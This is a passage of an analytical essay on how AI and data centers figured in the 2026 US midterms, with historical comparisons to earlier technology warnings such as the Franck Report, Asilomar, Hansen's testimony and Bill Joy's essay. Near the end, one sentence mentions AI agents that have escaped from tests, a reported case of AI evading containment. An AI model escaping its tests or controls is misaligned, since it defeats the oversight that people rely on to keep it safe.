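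By the morning after the general election, news organisations had called 12 of the competitive races in which AI or cryptocurrency super PACs had spent money. By White's count, the super PACs had backed the loser in nine of them, at a total cost of $74.7 million. Most of this came from cryptocurrency groups, which had spent more than $64 million in Ohio alone to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. White's figures for the individual races suggest that AI groups spent only about $7 million on the nine losers. All nine were Republicans in a very bad year for their party, so their defeats are weak evidence of what voters thought of AI regulation. One of them, Rhett Marques in Alabama, had even received support from Public First in his primary.

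White warned that the industry would describe the results very differently, using its overall win rate. A super PAC that backs 40 candidates with a 97% chance of winning and 10 with a 30% chance should expect about 42 wins, a success rate of 84%, even though it loses most of the races in which its money could have made a difference. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. This may earn it some goodwill from candidates who would have won anyway, which would be useful once voters have stopped watching.

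### Ballot measures on data centers

Voters in some places could decide on data centers directly. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counted 41 local measures, most of which proposed bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning, and reported that opponents of data centers won 39. Stan puts the number at 40. The Reason article came out a day earlier, so a late result might explain the difference.

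Measures like these tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the 41 places were not a random sample. But Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a national Gallup survey from May in which seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data center in their own community.

The measures are the clearest evidence for Culpepper's theory. A developer usually negotiates permits and tax breaks with a few local officials, who may depend on the company for technical information. In a referendum, it has to persuade thousands of residents who have already heard about the noise and the electricity bills.

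The issue also affected elections for higher office. Data centers were not on most ballots, but PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on them won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held.

### A major factor for half, the main problem for 1 percent

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters in exit polls called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, though data centers were not the most crucial issue. Reason reports that in October, 3% of voters had told NBC News that AI data centers were the country's most important issue. In September, 1% of Americans had named technology when Gallup asked an open question about the country's main problem.

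These figures are compatible because a voter can call many issues major factors but name only one as the main problem. Suppose exit pollsters ask about eight issues and the average voter calls four of them crucial or major. The average issue then scores 50%. If the same voters have to choose one, the average issue scores 12.5%, and most score much less because the cost of living takes a large share.

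The exit polls also mentioned data centers by name, whereas people answering Gallup had to think of them on their own. A woman who is furious that a data center raised her electricity bill might tell Gallup that the main problem is the cost of living, or she might see the data center as her town's problem rather than the country's. And the exit polls covered only voters, who had just lived through a campaign full of talk about data centers.

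AI still ranked low among national issues. In a spring survey of senior congressional staff, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that 6% expected AI and data centers to be among voters' three most important issues, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. In July, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that 84% of likely voters chose democracy, the economy, immigration or health care as their top issue, leaving 16% for all other issues.

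A small group can still decide a close race. If 3% of voters care most about data centers, and four-fifths of them vote for the candidate who opposes one, that candidate gets 2.4% of the total vote from this group and the opponent gets 0.6%. If the group would otherwise have split evenly, this adds 1.8 percentage points to the first candidate's margin.

### Whether data centers changed votes

Many commentators concluded that data centers helped the Democrats win. Chow (2026) wrote in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. According to CBS News, most people who opposed a data center in their community voted for Democrats. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a poll in which battleground voters preferred Democrats on the issue by 21 points. However, the poll was released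 by Climate Power, a campaign group with an interest in the result.

But opponents of data centers may have voted for Democrats for other reasons. CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed having one in their area, and that these opponents still voted mostly for Republicans, so party mattered more to them than data centers did.

Newsweek rated every member of Congress on a scale from AI sceptic to AI booster. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published, 13 were boosters. That figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If 85% of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect about 13 of 15 in any bad year for Republicans. Newsweek's Senate figure is wrong because it gives two out of five as 60%.

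The best evidence against a large effect comes from campaign advertising. Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. That is plausible, but Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to run these ads, in which case they would have done worse whatever their ads said.

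### Electricity bills or expert warnings

The people who voted against data centers mostly gave reasons unrelated to losing control of AI. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* lists local critics' complaints that the buildings are loud, lower property values, use too much energy and water, and raise utility bills. *Reason* says that voters' main concern is electricity prices. Fear for jobs may have added to the anger, but neither source mentions it as a reason for the opposition.

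The timing also suggests that the warnings were not the main cause. PBS News reports that opposition to data centers rose from 49% in an Annenberg poll earlier in the year to 61% in the summer, before Jacob Coxon resigned and other insiders spoke out in September. If growing fear of AI had turned Annenberg's respondents against data centers, they should also have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country, but over roughly the same months they did not.

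The warnings may still have made it easier for candidates to criticise the industry in the last two months of the campaign. The exit polls can't show this, because voters could call data centers a major factor whether they feared superintelligence or higher electricity bills. The expert warning closest to voters' complaints may be the passage on electricity in the paper that led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, though she and her colleagues were worried about the climate rather than household bills.

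### Reading the result

People who want more regulation treated the election as a victory. According to Stan, Public First called it "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, described voters fighting back against "tech oligarchs". Support for regulation existed before the campaign. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. But a town's ban on a data center doesn't show whether its residents want safety tests for AI models, and the company can build somewhere else.

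People close to the industry mostly discussed whether its political spending had worked. In June, Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call any of the strategies a complete success or failure. Fortune itself judged that AI companies had got very little for the millions they spent across 35 elections. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

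Not all sceptics of regulation played down the issue. The libertarian magazine *Reason* agreed that it had been a data center election, but called the opposition a "moral panic" and argued that data centers bring benefits. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, by Gardner and Jennifer Huddleston (2026) for the libertarian Cato Institute, separately covers AI's part in the campaign, its role in ballot questions and voters' decisions, and the effect of the results on policy debates.

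The campaign and the local votes went badly for the industry, but their effect on policy could be small. Newsweek found that the average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress held similar views on AI safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They differed clearly only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 on a scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) and Democrats averaged 1.97. Replacing Republicans with Democrats should therefore change Congress's attitude to data centers much more than its attitude to the dangers that Hinton and Bengio describe.

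Before the election, Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* predicted a brief opportunity to pass AI laws just after the midterms, followed by chaos once the next primaries begin. It also warned that public interest could fade if nobody offered popular policies. Congressional committees would write any such law, settling details that few voters will follow, and Leading the Future still has just over $20 million to spend.

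## How earlier warnings about technology were received

Physicists warned about the atomic bomb in 1945, molecular biologists about gene splicing in 1974, a NASA scientist about global warming in 1988, and a computer engineer about self-copying machines in 2000. All four warnings came from people with inside knowledge, but governments responded at very different speeds. Federal rules on gene splicing followed the biologists' warning within seven months. The engineer was interviewed on television after his warning, and three years later a new law funded more of the research that worried him.

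### The atomic scientists

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory sent the government a memo about the atomic bomb they had helped make possible. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that an arms race would start no later than the morning after the bomb was first demonstrated. It estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome America's head start and eight to ten to draw level. The scientists wanted to show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, before the United States used it on Japan.

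The public could not respond to the Franck Report because only six copies existed, all secret. The report itself described a danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". According to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*, the committee advising President Truman met again on 21 June and repeated that there was no alternative to using the bomb. Leo Szilard, one of the seven scientists who wrote the report, then tried to reach the president directly with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which had 69 co-signers. The Nuclear Museum recounts that General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project and had long disliked Szilard, did not pass the petition on until August. An assistant to the Secretary of War filed it as secret, and neither the secretary nor Truman saw it.

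The scientists were right about the arms race, since the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years later. They also doubted that Americans would support dropping the bomb on a city, because polls had shown that most opposed using poison gas, but in August 1945, 85% told Gallup that they approved. That forecast was poor, even considering that respondents had just seen the war end and knew little about radiation.

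After Hiroshima the scientists could speak openly, and everyone had seen what the bomb could do. They founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and lobbied Congress, which put atomic energy under civilian control within a year. International control took much longer; the first treaty limiting nuclear tests came in 1963. Officials disliked the scientists' methods. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) quotes David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, complaining in 1947 that "scaring the daylights out of everyone" would achieve nothing.

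Wiener, Hinton and Coxon were free to publish, so the secrecy of 1945 has no close parallel in AI, but the reasoning about a race has one. A month after Germany surrendered, Franck and colleagues wrote that American scientists had hurried to build the bomb mainly because they feared Germany would get it first.

### The Day After

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, an ABC film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Campaigners for a nuclear weapons freeze organised viewing parties to recruit people, and conservatives predicted hysteria. Surveys only partly support the view that the film changed public opinion, which Trippenbach and colleagues assume when they contrast nuclear war with AI.

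Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, both before and after it aired. They found no transformation in views of nuclear war or weapons, and no new movement. The one surprise was a gain for President Reagan, whose arms policy the film's supporters had hoped to undermine. Right after the film, his Secretary of State had said on ABC that American policy was meant to prevent such a war. Overpeck adds that hotlines set up for distressed viewers received few calls.

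Support for a nuclear freeze had little room to grow. By 1982, as many as eight in ten Americans already backed one in some polls, and hundreds of thousands marched for it in New York that June.

The film *The Day After* changed people's feelings more than their views on policy. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, interviewed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. After the film, nuclear war was more on people's minds, and they thought they were less likely to survive one. They also felt less able to do anything about it, yet were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities. The theory that hopeless people turn away from a threat would not have predicted that combination, though people may not act on their stated intentions.

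Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity around it. Another possible cause is the Soviet Union's walkout from arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, which was frightening in itself.

The most important viewer may have been Reagan, who saw the film at Camp David a month before it aired and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark reversal in his rhetoric and policy. Overpeck finds no immediate effect, since Reagan went ahead with new missiles in Europe and sped up research on missile defence. Reagan did become much keener on arms control over the next few years, but the Soviet military had also nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for an attack that autumn, so it is unclear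 how much the film contributed to the change.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine bacterial genes with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and then put the result into a bacterium related to those in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a younger microbiologist, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the second step. Within two years a new enzyme had made it much easier to join DNA from different species. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how, in July 1974, a committee of leading biologists under Berg asked scientists everywhere to join its members in putting off two kinds of experiment until they understood the hazards better.

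About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California the following February to decide how to resume. Berg chose the guests. Sixteen reporters attended on condition that they publish nothing until the end. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter demanding public participation, which the conference never formally discussed. On the last morning all but four or five people voted for a statement that let most work restart, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium, voted against the statement.

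The next day a National Institutes of Health (NIH) committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Fredrickson became head of the NIH that summer and had to administer the rules. He is therefore not a neutral historian, but he records plenty of confusion and bad temper.

The public had a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for DNA research. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who talked about Frankenstein, called hearings in June and July 1976. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments. The council also set up a citizens' board. After months of questioning scientists, the board recommended letting the research continue under the federal guidelines with a few additions. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports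 that the council decided in February 1977 to make those recommendations law. Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban failed.

The Cambridge citizens improved on the scientists' rules by extending them to privately funded laboratories. The NIH had applied them only to laboratories with federal funding. In GBH News' *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), the former councillor David Clem and the biologist Phillip Sharp say biotechnology companies chose the city because its rules were settled. Both men profited from the industry, Clem as a property developer and Sharp as a co-founder of Biogen. But Jonathan King, who testified about the dangers in 1976 and still wishes the rules were stronger, also calls them a step forward. The voters who decided on data centers in November 2026 mostly could only choose yes or no, and no board of residents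 had first studied the question for half a year, as one did in Cambridge.

The danger turned out to be much smaller than the biologists had feared. By 1977 specialists had concluded that the laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. The precautions may have prevented an accident, but no epidemic followed after the NIH began to relax them substantially at the end of 1978.

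### James Hansen's testimony

In 1981, 38% of American adults said they had heard or read about the greenhouse effect. When pollsters described the problem, nearly two-thirds called it somewhat or very serious, but AIP's *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026) says most would never have brought it up themselves. Polls on AI in 2026 found much the same pattern.

James Hansen, who ran a NASA climate institute, told Congress in November 1987 that serious warming was coming, but reporters took little notice. He suggested to Senator Timothy Wirth's staff that a hearing might work better in hot weather. They held the next one on 23 June 1988, during a drought and on a day of record heat in Washington.

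Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, was more careful than his reputation suggests. He claimed 99% confidence only that the warming was a real trend, because he put the probability of that much warming happening by chance at about 1%. He claimed "a high degree of confidence", without a number, that the greenhouse effect was the cause. He also said that nobody could blame a specific drought on it. Some reporters combined these claims and wrote that he was virtually certain the greenhouse effect had caused the 1988 drought. Several respected colleagues rebuked him in public.

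American newspapers published ten times as many articles on global warming in 1988 as in 1987. By September, 58% of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect, and members of Congress introduced about 32 climate bills. Coverage then fell, as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict, though it settled well above its earlier level. Governments signed a framework treaty in 1992 that set no binding limits on emissions. Fossil-fuel companies and conservative groups spent heavily to persuade people that there was nothing to worry about, and the world now emits far more carbon dioxide than it did when Hansen spoke.

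British scientists announced a hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals responsible. Television could show the hole on a coloured map, and the threat was skin cancer. But the chemicals were also a small business, and manufacturers could find substitutes for them. Climate change came largely from coal, oil and gas, which most of the economy ran on, so better pictures of it would probably not have produced a treaty in two years.

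Hansen correctly predicted that the climate would warm, and he was roughly right about how much. His middle scenario predicted somewhat more warming than occurred, mainly because greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide increased more slowly than he had assumed. Their growth slowed partly because the ozone agreement restricted chemicals that also trap heat.

### Bill Joy's essay

Bill Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, and had written some of the software that ran the early internet. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long article in the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) explained how a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar had alarmed him. Kurzweil thought intelligent robots could be built soon, and Joy respected his judgement.

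Joy argued that a robot, an engineered germ or a microscopic machine that can reproduce may become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had also needed rare materials and large facilities, while the new technologies might need only knowledge, which would let small groups cause mass destruction. He concluded that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research.

The essay got attention at once. Karin (2000), who directed a national computing partnership, wrote that it was "getting a lot of buzz" and mentioned a CNN interview. Officials held workshops on the social effects of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, including two that the National Nanotechnology Initiative dates to September 2000 and December 2003. The House Science Committee's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) announced a hearing on the same subject,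 tied to a bill to fund the field. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil told the committee that nanotechnology was not a single field that anyone could simply relinquish, and that there was a moral and economic case for continuing to develop it. Congress passed a funding law that year.

When Joy gave his warning, nobody had built a self-copying machine of the kind he described, so he had no event to point to. His friend Danny Hillis, another eminent computer designer, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy was writing about the whole twenty-first century, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

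### Who had to change

| Warning | Channel | What the public knew | Main opponents | Official action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists, 1945 | Secret memo and petition | Nothing | Military leaders and Truman's advisers | Civilian control after 1 year, test treaty after 18 | Arms race, as forecast |
| Molecular biologists, 1974 | Published appeal, then a conference | Very little | Some other biologists | Federal rules after 7 months | Danger smaller than feared |
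| Hansen, 1988 | Senate hearing | About half had heard of the problem | Fossil-fuel companies and conservatives | Treaty after 4 years, without binding limits | Warming, roughly as forecast |
| Joy, 2000 | Magazine essay | Mostly science fiction | Kurzweil and other technologists | Workshops and more research money | Undecided |

All four warnings got a hearing somewhere because insiders gave them, but that doesn't explain why one led to rules so much faster than the others. Hiroshima helped the atomic scientists get attention, and the heat of 1988 helped Hansen. The biologists succeeded without such a vivid event, perhaps because they did not need the public. They had to persuade a few hundred colleagues, most of whom depended on the same funding agency, and that agency was ready to turn their conclusions into rules. Their colleagues had to delay experiments by some months. Hansen was asking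 every country to change its energy supply, which no institution had the power to bring about.

This is a conjecture based on four cases, but it fits AI uncomfortably well. The biologists of 1974 promised to stop their own experiments, whereas most signatories of the March 2023 pause letter were asking others to stop, including companies whose investors wanted them to go faster. The heads of four AI companies came closer to the 1974 model when they endorsed slower development in September 2026, but they had not agreed on a pace and had rivals in China to consider.

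AI in 2026 has more in common with climate change than with gene splicing. The warnings threaten a huge industry, and public attention has jumped after a dramatic summer. One large difference is that several heads of AI companies have joined in the warnings, while oil executives did not. Another is that many people in 1988 saw the drought as a sign of the danger Hansen described, while most voters angry about data centers have not connected their electricity bills with the risk of losing control of AI.

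Joy's readers in 2000 had no machine to look at, whereas today's have agents that have escaped from tests.

### Clarke and Eddy's criteria

Richard Clarke, an American counterterrorism official who had warned about al-Qaeda before September 2001, wrote *Warnings* (2017) with R. P. Eddy, another former official. They wanted to help governments spot a Cassandra, someone who correctly predicts a disaster but is not believed. They studied seven people who had foreseen disasters, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud, and drew up a list of 24 features under four headings.

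They ask whether anyone could do something about the danger, whether it has happened before, and whether it sounds outlandish or too big to take in. They also ask whether the officials who would have to act understand the subject and know that acting is their job. The person giving the warning should be a proven technical expert who works from data and questions accepted opinion, and is often anxious and may be hard to like. Finally, they look at the critics, who may have money or reputations at stake, lack expertise, or say only that now is not the time.

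Several of these questions are sensible, but Clarke and Eddy drew the list from warnings they already knew to be right, and false alarms can have the same features. Suppose people issue 1,000 warnings of disaster, and 50 are correct. Anxious experts with data issue 45 of the correct warnings (90%) and 570 of the 950 false ones (60%). Only 45 of their 615 warnings are correct, or about 7%, which is hardly better than the 5% for warnings in general. Anyone who studies only the correct warnings will see that most came from anxious experts and overestimate how well this feature identifies a correct warning.

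Some of the criteria are worse than uninformative. If it counts in a warning's favour that it sounds outlandish and that established experts reject it, a crank's warning can score well on those traits alone.

Knowing the ending also distorts how people judge the evidence. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how it ended rated that outcome as more likely than those who were not told. In further experiments, he found the same effect even when he asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome. Readers who know that New Orleans flooded are in the same position when they read about an engineer who predicted it, so the engineer looks obviously right and the officials look foolish.

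Clarke and Eddy also applied the list to seven people whose warnings were still unresolved in 2017, including Hansen on rising seas and Yudkowsky on AI. This is a much fairer test because the outcomes were not yet known. One of the seven, the journalist Laurie Garrett, warned of a pandemic, and COVID-19 arrived three years later. This success is weak evidence for the list, since many experts expected a pandemic sooner or later.

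### Paul Ehrlich and the millennium bug

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He had data on population growth, felt a strong sense of urgency and was good on television. He would have matched much of Clarke and Eddy's list, although he specialized in butterflies rather than farming. Terrible famines did occur in the 1970s, but they killed far fewer people than he had predicted, and food production grew faster than population.

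The new wheat varieties that produced much of the increase in harvests were already spreading in India and Pakistan when Ehrlich's book came out. That makes it hard to credit the harvests to warnings like his, though some of his defenders say such warnings prevented the disaster. The fear of overpopulation also did harm by helping to justify a campaign in which India sterilised about eight million people in a single year, many of them under pressure. That harm is evidence against the claim that it is always safer to heed a warning.

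Engineers warned about the millennium bug through the 1990s. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Americans spent roughly $100 billion on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the warnings had been a hoax.

Italy and Russia spent much less on fixing the millennium bug and also had few problems, as doubters point out, but they depended less on old software and could use fixes that companies elsewhere had already paid for. The fault was certainly real. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong estimate of their baby's risk of Down's syndrome. The engineers were probably right that the software needed repair, even though forecasts that civilisation would collapse were probably wrong.

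Successful precautions can make a sound warning look foolish. The best way to test whether a warning was sound is to see what happens where people take fewer precautions. Biologists could do this by relaxing the DNA rules, and economists could compare Italy with the United States. Testing the danger Hinton describes would be much harder, because a country that skipped the precautions would also put everyone else at risk.
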